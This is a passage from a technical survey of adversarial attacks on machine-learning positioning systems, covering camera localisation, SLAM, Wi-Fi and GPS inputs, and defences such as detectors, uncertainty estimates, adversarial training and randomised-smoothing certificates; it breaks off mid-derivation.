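As another safeguard, SLAM systems correct accumulated drift when they recognise a place they have visited before, a step known as loop closure. A false recognition instead distorts an accurate map. Nemcovsky and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which simple, highly textured patches at chosen locations caused this. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) attacked the network that picks out image features for a SLAM system, found the system vulnerable, and called for stronger checks in the later stages. In *Adversary is on the Road*, Chen, Wang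 and colleagues report altering a SLAM system's position with a patch designed to go unnoticed.

The methods differ in how an attack moves the position, and also in how much anyone has tested them:

| Method | How an attack moves the position | Geometric check | Attacks on the input, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute pose regression | Shifts it gradually | None | None known |
| Pose estimation from several images | Distorts the relation between views | In some systems | Digital and printed |
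| Scene coordinate regression | Moves the predicted points | Yes | None known |
| Visual place recognition | Switches to another stored image | Optional | Digital |
| Visual odometry and SLAM | Adds an error that later steps inherit | Mainly in SLAM | Digital and simulated |

The lack of published attacks on scene coordinate regression is the more surprising of the two gaps, since it is among the more accurate methods. Security researchers have studied other questions about it. *Seeing Through the Weights* (2026), for example, examines what a trained network reveals about the scene it has learned. The lack of published attacks is not evidence that the method is safe.

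Some newer systems, such as Dang and Li's MultiLoc, remove the geometric solver to save time. MultiLoc retrieves its reference images with NetVLAD, one of the networks Li and Shang tested. When they disturbed NetVLAD's features, its share of correct answers fell from 81.9% to 60.8%.

MultiLoc's regressor is also exposed because its training started from the weights of VGGT, a public network that reconstructs scenes and camera poses from several images. Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, trained a generator that perturbs all the views of a scene together. It takes 50 to 500 milliseconds per scene, compared with 25 to 200 seconds for an attack that optimises each scene separately. A single fixed perturbation for all images had little more effect than random noise.

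Song and colleagues trained the generator solely to collapse VGGT's three-dimensional points towards a single spot, but the estimated camera poses also got worse. They attribute this to the internal layers that all of VGGT's outputs share. Because MultiLoc's training started from VGGT's weights, some of the generator's perturbations might also work against it, but nobody appears to have tested this.

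## Why are adversarial inputs hard to tell from genuine ones?

An adversarial input can be indistinguishable from a genuine one in three senses:

- *Perceptual*: a person who compares the altered input with the original sees no difference.
- *Statistical*: no test can separate altered inputs from genuine ones without also flagging many genuine ones.
- *Plausible output*: the reported position is somewhere the device could really be.

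In research on images, an adversarial input is hard to tell from a genuine one because the two look alike. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, by Malone, Claxton and colleagues, tests the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on 3,876 street images. The attack changed the images only subtly, but it raised the mean position error of MixVPR, a place-recognition network, from 2.9 to 353.5 metres. The median error rose only from 1 to 8 metres, so very large errors on some images account for most of the increase in the mean.

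Perceptual similarity matters little for radio signals because nobody looks at a fingerprint before the network processes it. Wang and colleagues judged how visible their perturbations were by drawing AdvLoc's channel state information (CSI) as images, but a phone's user sees only a dot on a map, which can look plausible anywhere on it. A classifier's mistake is obvious when it labels a dog as a ship, but if a network puts a phone in the east corridor instead of the west one, someone has to compare the dot with the surroundings to notice the error.

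That leaves the software to find the attack by statistical means. Suppose a detector flags a share $h$ of attacked inputs and a share $a$ of genuine ones. Whatever the detector does with the input,

$$h-a\le D,$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions of inputs. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With $D=0.5$, a detector that flags 1% of genuine inputs can catch at most 51% of attacks. The more genuine inputs vary, the more easily an attack of a given size can overlap with them.

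### How much do genuine signals vary?

Gufran, Tiku and Pasricha (2023), in *STELLAR*, recorded Wi-Fi signals with three phones at the same place and time. For two of the access points, the average readings in decibels relative to one milliwatt were:

| Access point | Samsung Galaxy S7 | OnePlus 3 | LG V20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −47 | −41 | −79 |
| Second | −71 | −90 | −80 |

The phones' readings differ by up to 38 decibels. In Patil and colleagues' experiment, changes of at most 2 decibels were enough to cause a 200-metre error. A fixed correction for each phone would not remove the difference, because the OnePlus reads 6 decibels higher than the Samsung for the first access point and 19 decibels lower for the second.

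Some of this variation comes from software. Most manufacturers do not explain how they compute signal strength, according to *Static vs. Dynamic Databases for Indoor Localization based on Wi-Fi Fingerprinting* (2024), and a firmware or operating system update can change the readings on the same phone. Surveyors who return to the same spot may also hold the phone differently or face another way.

Signals also change over time. Gufran and colleagues took readings with one phone at the same spot over eight months. The reading from one access point was −75 on the first day, −69 after a month, −90 after four months and, after eight, −100, the value they used for no signal. Another access point disappeared for several weeks and then came back. Over shorter periods, people walking past or someone opening a metal cabinet can change the readings.

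The list of access points changes too. *Deep Learning Methods for Fingerprint-Based Indoor Positioning* (2022) describes a survey of a library wing that detected 77 access points in the first month and a total of 448 by the fifteenth. CSI also changes over time. In *Spatial and Temporal Generalization of CSI-based Neural Positioning* (2026), networks trained on one week's measurements in an office were significantly less accurate on another week's, though training on both weeks helped.

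This variation can hide an attack, especially one that changes few readings. Suppose, for illustration, that genuine readings vary independently around known averages, with a standard deviation of 4 decibels. A 2-decibel change to one reading is then impossible to spot. If the attacker changes all 520 readings by 2 decibels, a test on the sum of the squared deviations would catch most such attacks. That sum is about 520 × 16 = 8,320 for a genuine fingerprint, with a standard deviation of 516, and the attack adds 520 × 4 = 2,080, or four standard deviations. If the attacker can change only 20 readings, the attack adds just 80, less than a sixth of a standard deviation, and the test is nearly useless.

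But real variation isn't independent across access points. A different phone that reads every access point 6 decibels higher adds 520 × 6² = 18,720 to the total, nine times as much as the attack adds. A detector based on this total must either reject the new phone or let the attack through.

Natural variation in the inputs hides the size of a perturbation, but its pattern causes the error. In Patil's experiment, four months of natural change added only about 4 metres to the mean error. An attacker who must also imitate natural patterns has fewer perturbations to choose from. Attacks also took much more computation under the physical restrictions that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes imposed.

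### A perturbation smaller than GPS error

In one wireless system, the ordinary error in the input is several times larger than the change an attacker makes to it. Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2022), in *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning*, attacked a network that takes positions as input rather than producing them. In their simulation, four base stations each serve five phones in a square 250 metres across. The phones report their GPS positions, and the network turns these 40 coordinates into a transmission power for each phone in a cell. The total power in a cell must not exceed 500 milliwatts. The attacker knows the network and alters the reported coordinates to push the total above that limit.

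On 500 sets of unaltered positions, the network never exceeded the limit. Manoj and colleagues then moved every phone's reported position by 28 centimetres. The larger of their two networks exceeded the limit in 91% of cases when they chose the directions by projected gradient descent (PGD), and in 18% when they chose them at random. For the smaller network, the figures were 58% and less than 5%.

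GPS positions are typically wrong by up to a couple of metres, so Manoj and colleagues argue that no detection algorithm at the base station could notice the change. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose GPS errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 metres per coordinate. The attack moves each of the 40 coordinates by 20 centimetres, so the perturbation's $\ell_2$ length is $0.2\sqrt{40}$, or about 1.3 metres. This is 0.63 standard deviations, which makes $D$ about 0.25. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best possible detector would catch only about 5% of attacks, even if it were given the true positions and the exact pattern of the attack.

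The output of this network is much easier to check. Adding up the five powers shows whether their total exceeds 500 milliwatts. This check catches every successful attack in the experiment, because success is defined as exceeding that limit. A total over the limit does not prove that anyone attacked, since random shifts can also cause one, and ordinary GPS errors are larger than the shifts in the test.

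An output can be within a hard limit and still be wrong. Manoj and colleagues also considered an attacker who wants to reduce the network's total data rate. With shifts of up to 71 centimetres, FGSM cut the share of cases that reached 50 bits per second per hertz from 50% to 20%. Scaling the powers to fit the limit recovered only part of the loss. A coordinate is even harder to check, because its only limit is the edge of the map.

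### Does predictive uncertainty rise under attack?

A network can estimate the uncertainty of each position it outputs, and the positioning system can reject positions that are too uncertain. Data uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, such as two corridors that look the same, and more training data does not reduce it. Model uncertainty comes from a shortage of training data similar to the input, so it should rise if an attack makes the input unlike anything in the training data.

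An early test of this idea in regression came from Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Evidential Regression*. Their network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for each quantity it predicts. The prediction is $\gamma$, and the two uncertainties, written as variances, are

$$\text{data: }\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{model: }\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

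The number $\nu$ acts as a count of imaginary measurements that support the prediction. With $\alpha=3$, $\beta=8$ and $\nu=4$, the data uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the model uncertainty has one of 1 metre. If $\nu$ falls to 0.25, the standard deviation of the model uncertainty grows to 4 metres. During training, a penalty proportional to the error times $2\nu+\alpha$ pushes the network away from assigning strong support to wrong predictions.

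Amini and colleagues trained such a network to estimate the distance to each point in indoor photographs, then attacked it with FGSM. Larger perturbations increased both the error and the model uncertainty, and the uncertainty was highest in the parts of the image where the error was largest. This is encouraging, but the experiment used a one-step attack on depth estimation, and the researchers said they were not proposing a defence against state-of-the-art attacks.

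Camera pose regression particularly needs an uncertainty estimate, because the network returns a pose for every image, even one taken somewhere it was never trained on. In *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression*, Zangeneh, Dekel and colleagues estimate model uncertainty with two networks. A decoder generates candidate poses from the image. An encoder compresses each candidate into two numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the pose from those numbers and the image. The two networks were trained together on the training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image.

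The researchers measured how well the uncertainty ranked the predictions from most to least accurate. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking, and 0 would mean no relation. Across 18 scenes, the average correlation was 0.45 for position and 0.35 for rotation, with results close to zero in some scenes. An older method, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off, averaged 0.12 for both.

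The uncertainty also stopped rising once errors became very large. On a route that only partly overlapped the training route, leaving out errors above 50 metres raised the correlation between uncertainty and position error from 0.62 to 0.75. An alarm can still work if the uncertainty levels off at a high value, but it can't show whether the position is wrong by 60 metres or 200. Zangeneh and colleagues tested unfamiliar routes and lighting, not adversarial images, which may be harder to detect because they can differ from familiar images by only a few brightness steps per pixel.

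Newer methods use uncertainty inside the position calculation as well as to judge the result:

- *SCREP* (2025) brings evidential learning to scene coordinate regression.
- *ACE-G* (2025) estimates an uncertainty for each image patch and discards the most doubtful patches before the geometric solver computes the pose. This would help against a patterned billboard if the billboard's patches received high uncertainties. If they received low ones, the filter would keep them and might discard good patches instead.
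- *UQ-Loc* (2026) works on laser scans. It predicts how far each scene point may be off in every direction, and its solver takes this into account when it judges whether a point fits a pose. The change made the estimated poses more accurate.
- *CondUQ* (2026) models the rotation errors of Reloc3r, a relative pose network, and aims for calibrated uncertainty. If a calibrated method states a 90% range, the true value falls inside it about nine times in ten.

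Calibration holds only on average, for inputs like those used to set it. An attacker selects inputs for which the error is unusually large, so an uncertainty range that is right for nine in ten genuine images could be wrong for nearly all attacked ones. *CondUQ* also calculates its uncertainty from Reloc3r's internal description of each image, so a perturbation that changes this description affects both the estimated pose and the uncertainty.

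### Distance from the training data

A simpler detector measures how far the input lies from the nearest training example. Call this distance $d(x)$. For any perturbation $\delta$,

$$d(x+\delta)\le d(x)+\|\delta\|.$$

The perturbation budget limits how unusual the attack can make the input. If the detector has to accept a new phone whose readings are 6 decibels off, it will accept most fingerprints that an attacker has changed by 2 decibels.

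A better test compares the input with training data from the reported position. If a network places a phone 200 metres from its true position, the fingerprints stored for the reported position will mostly list different access points from those in the phone's input. This test should expose many of the errors in Patil's experiment, provided the system keeps the survey data. It would be less effective against an error of 3 metres, because fingerprints from neighbouring positions are similar.

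HR-APR, a 2024 method that Zangeneh and colleagues included in their comparison, applies the same idea to cameras by looking for a training image that is similar in both appearance and pose. Its score had an average rank correlation of 0.39 with position error. The score reaches a fixed maximum when the predicted pose is far from all training poses, and Zangeneh and colleagues consider this an efficient and practical way to reject outliers.

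A detector can also learn what attacked inputs look like. Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, trained one on simulated 5G data from central Boston. Their linear regression model predicts how much a signal weakens on its way to a user, not where the user is. FGSM raised its squared error by 33%, from 38.5 to 51.4. A classifier trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked records identified the attacked ones with about 98% precision and recall, and removing them reduced the error to 37.6.

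The 98% is probably too optimistic for real use. The classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, and half of its data were attacked. The perturbation may also have been easy to spot. Its size appears to be $10^{-10}$ in each input's own unit, and one of the inputs is received power in watts, which can itself be that small. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise impossible power values. Legashev and colleagues note that larger perturbations cause deviations strong enough to stand out as outliers.

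Detectors have often failed against attackers who knew about them. Manoj and colleagues point this out for earlier methods, and *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) shows it for uncertainty estimates.

### Agreement with motion sensors, maps and other positions

Information that does not pass through the attacked network is harder for the attacker to control. A phone, for instance, can use its motion sensors to predict its current position from its position a few seconds ago. Suppose the error in this prediction has a standard deviation of 2 metres and the error in a Wi-Fi fix has a standard deviation of 3 metres. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+3^2}$, or 3.6 metres. A system that raises an alarm at three standard deviations will detect a jump of 200 metres but will usually miss one of 5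 metres.

The system also has to decide how long to rely on the motion track. If it restarts the track from every accepted fix, each check covers only the latest movement, and an error that builds up slowly may never trigger an alarm. If it keeps the track running, the track becomes less accurate and the threshold has to increase to allow for that. The track's error gets worse when people move their phones from hand to pocket. In *Smartphone Indoor Localization Enhanced by Hierarchical Multi-Sensor Context Recognition* (2026), the error of several motion-tracking methods kept growing after such changes, although the paper's own method stayed comparatively stable.

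Checking positions against a map would probably have caught some of the worst errors in Patil's experiment, because it can rule out positions inside walls or beyond the edge of the site. It would not catch a wrong position in an ordinary corridor.

Comparing two positioning sources works if they fail independently. Manoj and colleagues suggest that a base station could use its own coarse estimate of a phone's location to detect large changes to the reported location. For Wi-Fi, a system might compare the fingerprint position with distances calculated from signal travel times. But *Crowdsourcing Ubiquitous Indoor Localization with Non-Cooperative Wi-Fi Ranging* (2025) reports that each pair of devices has its own offset, so those distances need correcting. Two networks that process the same fingerprint are a weak check on each other, since one perturbation may mislead both.

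These checks cap the error that can go unnoticed, but a cap of several metres is still far too loose for a factory robot.

### Stealthier spoofing looks more like normal data

Evidence from real attacks comes from satellite positioning, where spoofers imitate the satellite signals. In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) studied fleets in which some vehicles report false positions. Their software gives each reported position a "localisation trust" score between 0 and 1, which does not measure users' trust.

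The scores were calibrated on two sets of recordings. One contains about 158,000 genuine and spoofed observations from a drone, and the other about 62,000 genuine and 6,900 spoofed ones from ground robots. The inputs include signal strength, the number of visible satellites and the consistency of the measured distances. Genuine observations mostly received high scores and spoofed ones lower scores, but the two groups overlapped more as the attacks became stealthier.

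Averaging over time makes small differences easier to detect. A quarter of genuine scores fall below the alarm threshold of 0.673, so an alarm on every low score would be useless. The monitor instead averages 67 scores, taken one per minute. Genuine scores have a mean of 0.763, so if they were independent and roughly bell-shaped, the average for a genuine vehicle would almost never fall below the threshold. However, the monitor needs over an hour to classify a vehicle from its position scores.

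Francos and colleagues simulated taxis in San Francisco. Dishonest vehicles reported positions next to waiting passengers, received the jobs and never picked anyone up. Position scores detected large falsifications early but were less effective against small ones. A second monitor, which tracked completed pickups, expired requests and reassigned jobs, was slower but also caught vehicles whose positions looked normal. Using both left the fewest dishonest vehicles in service.

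The recordings are stronger evidence than the simulation of how position scores behave. The simulated score depends on the distance between the reported position and an independent reference. The simulation uses the true position as that reference, but a real fleet would need another reliable source. Monitoring outcomes also suits a taxi company better than one person with a phone, who may discover an error only after arriving at the wrong place.

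### How good does a detector have to be?

Malone and colleagues worked out how accurate a detector must be to help a robot navigate. They simulated detectors with random numbers rather than building one. A "75%" detector, for example, flagged 75% of attacked images and 25% of clean ones.

The robot travels through zones at one of two speeds. Only one speed is safe in each zone, and the robot does not know in advance which. The attacker alters 10% of the images at the safe speed and 70% at the other. The robot ignores position estimates that the detector flags. After ten alarms, it tries both speeds and continues at the one that triggers fewer alarms.

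With three place-recognition networks, indoors and outdoors, the 75% detector reduced the mean error by 42% to 60%. For NetVLAD indoors, it reduced the mean from 1.35 to 0.69 metres, and a 95% detector with 5% false alarms reduced it to 0.49 metres. A detector that flagged half of all images, attacked or not, had almost no effect on the error. The maximum error hardly changed, because a single missed attack can be enough to produce it. For NetVLAD, it was 35.5 metres without a detector and 34.2 metres with the best one.

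Real detectors may help less than these simulated ones, because they are likely to miss the stealthiest attacks rather than miss attacks at random. The robot also benefited from being able to escape most attacks by changing speed.

The experiment involved constant attacks. At a steady speed, the robot would meet an altered image about 40% of the time, so even the 75% detector would be right in two alarms out of three. For most users of positioning systems, attacks are presumably far rarer. If a share $\pi$ of fixes is attacked, the share of alarms that are real is

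$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)a}.$$

Suppose that an attacker alters 1 position fix in 10,000, and that a detector flags 99% of altered fixes and 1% of genuine ones. Among a million fixes, it flags 99 of the 100 altered fixes and 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are for real attacks.

| Share of fixes attacked | Real alarms, 99% detection and 1% false alarms | Real alarms, 75% detection and 25% false alarms |
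|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 3% |
| 4 in 10 | 99% | 67% |

Legashev and colleagues measured 98% precision on balanced data. If their classifier kept the same error rates but only 1 record in 10,000 was attacked, its precision would fall to about 0.6%.

At one position fix per second, a 1% false-alarm rate means 36 false alarms an hour, and users may start to ignore all alarms. If 1 fix in 10,000 is attacked, the detector can flag at most about 1 in 10,000 genuine fixes for at least half of its alarms to be real. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real.

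A system could wait for three alarms in a row. If alarms were independent, this would cut false alarms from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, and the detector would still catch 97% of attacks that lasted three fixes. But false alarms tend to have lasting causes. An unfamiliar phone looks unusual at every fix, and an access point that someone has moved stays in its new place, so three alarms in a row may be little more informative than one.

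## What do defences achieve, and what can they guarantee?

The best published defences have cut the error under attack by half or more, but most attackers in those tests did not try to get around the defence. A certificate avoids this weakness because it holds for every change up to a stated size. Researchers have computed certificates for camera localisation, but these only cover changes much smaller than those used in successful attacks.

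### What should the training aim for?

Adversarial training has the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The inner maximisation attacks a training input $x$ with true output $y$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the resulting loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) or projected gradient descent (PGD) supplies the perturbation, and the network learns to resist whatever that attack finds.

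The objective rewards giving the same output everywhere within the budget. That suits a classifier, because a slightly altered picture of a dog still shows a dog. In regression, a small change in the input can mean a small change in the true answer. Suppose two surveyed points are 3 metres apart and their fingerprints differ by 3 decibels at every access point. With a budget of 2 decibels, an attacker can reach some of the same inputs from both points. The network is then trained to give two positions for one input, and the best compromise is the midpoint, 1.5 metres from each. A larger budget merges more points, until the network outputs the middle of the building for every input. Huang and colleagues saw this kind of trade-off between accuracy and robustness in their adversarially trained network.

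A cheaper approximation penalises slopes. To first order, the worst perturbation within an $\ell_p$ budget changes a single output by

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f\|_{p^*},\qquad p^*=\frac{p}{p-1}.$$

For a per-input budget, $p^*$ is 1 and the penalty is the sum of the absolute slopes, the same sum that produced the 104-metre shift in the 520-input example. Nguyen and Raff object that this penalty also treats every change in the output as a fault. If the true function is steeper than the network, the penalty still pushes the network to be flatter.

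### A penalty that leaves room for real change

Nguyen and Raff begin with a simple stability penalty:

$$\ell\big(y-f(x)\big)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\Big[\ell\big(f(x)-f(x+\Delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is a random perturbation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a network with a constant output, so only the ordinary loss in the first term trains the network to predict accurately.

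The next step is to decide how much change to allow. Ideally the allowance would equal the change in the true function, which nobody knows, so Nguyen and Raff estimate it from the training data. Let $x_i^{(1)}$ be the training input nearest to $x_i$, and $y_i^{(1)}$ its label. The true output changes by about $|y_i-y_i^{(1)}|$ between the two inputs, so the network may change by that much for free. They draw $\Delta$ from a ball whose radius is a chosen multiple of the distance between the two inputs, which keeps the test region small where data are dense. With $D_i=f(x_i)-f(x_i+\Delta)$, the penalty becomes

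$$\Omega_i=\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\Big[\ell\big(D_i\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[\,|D_i|>|y_i-y_i^{(1)}|\,\big]\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose the nearest fingerprint comes from a point 2 metres away. A perturbation that moves the output by 1.5 metres then costs nothing. One that moves it by 3 metres costs 9 under a squared loss, because the whole movement counts once it exceeds the allowance.

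The penalty averages over random perturbations, which do far less damage than an attack of the same size. It can still help against attacks because the average depends on the model's gradient. For a linear model and random changes of up to $r$ in each input, the mean squared change in the output is $r^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2/3$, so reducing it also makes the model less sensitive to attacks.

Nguyen and Raff tested the penalty on the six regression tasks described earlier, against an attacker who knew the defended network's weights. These are the mean squared errors, each in its task's own units:

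| Task | Clean, no defence | Clean, stability penalty | PGD, no defence | PGD, slope penalty | PGD, stability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.7 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 37.3 | 25.0 |
| Crime | 1,840 | 252 | 2,010 | 1,910 | 287 |
| Medical scans | 94 | 145 | 522 | 376 | 321 |
| Program risk | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.322 | 0.157 | 0.251 |
| Ship compressor | 0.00034 | 0.00031 | 0.0173 | 0.0142 | 0.0118 |
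| Ship turbine | 0.00014 | 0.00016 | 0.0132 | 0.0133 | 0.0127 |

The stability penalty gave the lowest attacked error on five tasks. The slope penalty did better on the program-risk task, where tuning chose a strength 29 times the attack size. The sevenfold improvement on the crime data comes mostly from a better fit to clean data, although the attack also added less to the defended error (35) than to the undefended error (170). On the medical scans, the defence improved robustness but raised the clean error by half. The difference on the turbine task is smaller than the variation between training runs.

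These networks had only one hidden layer, so the results are mainly early evidence that a regression defence should allow for real change. The allowance would also need to be modified for a Wi-Fi survey, because surveyors usually record several fingerprints at each point. The nearest neighbour therefore often has exactly the same position, which reduces the allowance to zero.

### Distrusting some of the transmitters

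Positioning systems usually combine measurements from several transmitters or receivers, and an attacker may control only some of them. *Sec5GLoc* (Alla and Loscri, 2025) uses this to protect a 5G system with eight base stations in a warehouse of about 1,200 square metres. Its network extracts features from the signal at each station and also receives the stations' coordinates and the differences in arrival time. It then uses attention to give each station a learned weight, which can be lower for a station whose signal disagrees with the others.

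They tested this by editing recorded signals. At the station with the highest weight, they added a false echo half as strong as the main signal, timed as if the device were 5 metres closer. The mean error rose by 0.23 metres, from 0.58 to 0.81. In a version without attention, the mean error rose by about 1.38 metres.

The attack was probably mild. Removing the station's signal raised the error to 0.93 metres, so the falsified signal still helped the network somewhat. The attacker knew which station had the most influence but did not tune the echo to the network. Alla and Loscri did not use adversarial training, and they warn that someone who knows the model could mislead several stations at once in a geometrically consistent way.

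*Securing WiFi Fingerprint-based Indoor Localization Systems from Malicious Access Points* (Shifat, Ela and Jahan, 2025) presents a defence that tries to identify malicious access points and replace their readings. The locator it protects is a set of decision trees rather than a neural network. The defence groups incoming fingerprints by predicted location and compares them with the original survey. It treats an access point as malicious if its readings vary too much at any surveyed point, or if its average reading has shifted at every one. It then uses readings from the other access points to estimate the correct values for the malicious ones, corrects the stored survey and the new fingerprints, and retrains the locator.

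The test used measurements taken over 25 months on one floor of a library, with 40 selected access points. The simulated attacks removed an access point's signal, replaced its readings with random values, or added a fixed or random offset to them. Detection accuracy stayed above 95% when 10% to 50% of the access points were malicious, although the system missed nearly a tenth of those with a fixed offset. When half were malicious, the undefended locator's errors grew markedly, while the defended locator's errors were almost the same as without an attack. Performance deteriorated once more than about 60% were malicious.

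None of these attacks took the detector into account, and its rules look easy to evade. The variance limit corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30 decibels, so an attacker who changes readings by 2 decibels in a single corridor stays far below it. The average readings elsewhere don't change, so the other rule doesn't raise an alarm either. The method is therefore better suited to detecting broken or crudely falsified access points than adversarial examples.

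### Training on attacks and cleaning the input

SENTINEL, a Wi-Fi system that Gufran, Anandathirtha and Pasricha published in 2024, combines adversarial training with a capsule network, in which small groups of neurons represent both whether a feature is present and how it is arranged. They trained it on one phone and tested it on eight phones in five buildings. During training, they used FGSM to change every access point's reading by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10 decibels. In testing, they simulated attacks using FGSM, PGD and the momentum iterative method (MIM), with budgets of up to 0.5 and from none to all of the access points under attack.

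Averaged over these tests, the network's mean error was 2.82 times lower with adversarial training than without it. The researchers then set up real rogue access points, each imitating a legitimate one, and collected fingerprints with up to five of them running. On these fingerprints, adversarial training made the mean error 2.27 times lower. This is among the few tests of a positioning defence against real transmissions, although the researchers did not tune the rogue signals to mislead the network.

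Part of the gain may come from better handling of unfamiliar phones. FGSM training also gave the lowest errors without an attack, which Gufran and colleagues attribute to features that depend less on the device. They found that FGSM training protected better against PGD than PGD training did, and suggest that the more complex attacks caused overfitting. But the training attacks may not have been equally strong, because the printed PGD formula, like Patil's, scales the gradient.

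Gufran and colleagues describe their attacker as "gray-box", with little information about the system. This description fits the rogue access points better than the simulated attacks, because FGSM requires gradients from some network. They report no attack designed specifically to defeat SENTINEL.

A different approach is to repair the fingerprint before the locator processes it. *TransGAN-Based Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes adv-LG, which trains a generative adversarial network, a pair of competing networks, to map attacked fingerprints back to clean ones. On two public Wi-Fi datasets, including the UJIIndoorLoc survey that Patil and colleagues attacked, adv-LG outperformed adversarial training, Gaussian smoothing and an autoencoder under several typical attacks. The abstract reports "significant advantages" but doesn't give errors in metres or state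 whether the attacker knew about the defence. *Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks Using DCGAN* applies a similar method to channel state information.

How well this design works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The defended system computes $f(c(x))$, where $c$ is the cleaner and $f$ is the locator. If the attacker knows only about $f$, $c$ may remove the perturbation. An attacker who knows about both can use the gradient of $f(c(x))$ to search for a perturbation that survives cleaning, so a fair test must include this attack.

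*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what certificates contribute to security, describes a cycle in which each defence stops one known attack and is then defeated by a new one. Of the defences here, only Nguyen and Raff's has a published result against an attacker who clearly had full access to the defended network. Their test used PGD, so it cannot rule out adversarial examples that PGD failed to find.

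### Guarantees from averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and combines the outputs. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the combined output cannot change much either. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for classifiers, where the combined output is the most frequent label. For 49% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier was correct and guaranteed to remain correct under any perturbation of $\ell_2$ length below 0.5.

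For regression, the obvious combination is the average,

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in each input. This needs no retraining of the base network, as *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) points out. But if the outputs have no limit, a single absurd one can drag the average anywhere.

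Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, therefore define robustness through probability. The user chooses an accepted range for the output and a probability $P$ with which the answer must fall inside it. Suppose a share $p_A$ of the noisy outputs falls inside the range at the original input. If an attacker moves the input by a distance $R$, that share can drop, but not below

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-R/s\big),$$

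where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this equal to $P$ gives the certified radius

$$R=s\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(P)\big).$$

With $s=0.1$, $p_A=99\%$ and $P=90\%$, the radius is about 0.10.

Median smoothing uses the middle output instead of the average, so a few extreme values have little effect. The same property of Gaussian noise limits how far an attack can shift the median. If the attacker moves the input by at most $s$, the new median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original noisy outputs. If those percentiles are 11 and 15 metres along a corridor, the reported position stays within that range.

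Alpha-smoothing is a compromise between the average and the median. It sorts the outputs, discards a share $\alpha$ from each end and averages the rest. The 2024 conference paper *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, by Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, bases its guarantee on counting bad outputs. Suppose each of 50 noisy outputs has a 90% chance of being acceptable, and the method discards ten from each end. There is about a 99% chance that no more than ten are bad, in which case the method discards all the bad ones, even if they lie on the same side. The trimmed average is therefore more reliable than a single output.

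### Certificates for camera localisation

RS-Reg and alpha-smoothing have both been tested on DSAC*, a scene coordinate regression system, using images from Cambridge Landmarks, a public set of outdoor scenes. This makes them unusually relevant to positioning. In the Great Court scene, RS-Reg needed a wider accepted range for the smoothed output than for the base network's output. Alpha-smoothing achieved almost the same result without widening the range. Alpha-smoothing also improved on the base network in two other scenes, King's College and St Mary's Church.

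The guarantees are loose, however. In Great Court, the researchers accepted errors of up to 5 metres in each coordinate and required a success probability of 80%, so one answer in five may fall outside the accepted range even within the certified radius. They estimated $p_A$ from 100 noisy copies of each image, at a confidence level of 75%. Some images, including ones with poor lighting or obstructed views, received no certificate.

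The radii are also small compared with the changes made in attacks on cameras. With 100 samples at that confidence level, $p_A$ can be certified no higher than about 98.6%, which keeps the radius below $2.2s$. The largest noise level was 0.1, so no image could have a certified radius above 0.22. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of a 480 by 854 image by one brightness step gives a change with an $\ell_2$ length of at least 2.5. Li and Shang's attack on visual place recognition allowed changes of up to eight brightness steps.

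The published "certified median error" also depends on a penalty that the researchers chose. When a perturbation exceeds the certified radius, the calculation adds a fixed 1.5 metres to the error, but the actual error could be much larger.

### How far does a certificate reach for a Wi-Fi fingerprint?

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, return to the plain average and certify that the smoothed output itself moves by no more than a tolerance $e$. They start with the variance $C$ of the base network's noisy outputs. Shifting the input by $\delta$ gives some noisy copies more weight and others less. If $w$ is the ratio of the new weight to the old, then

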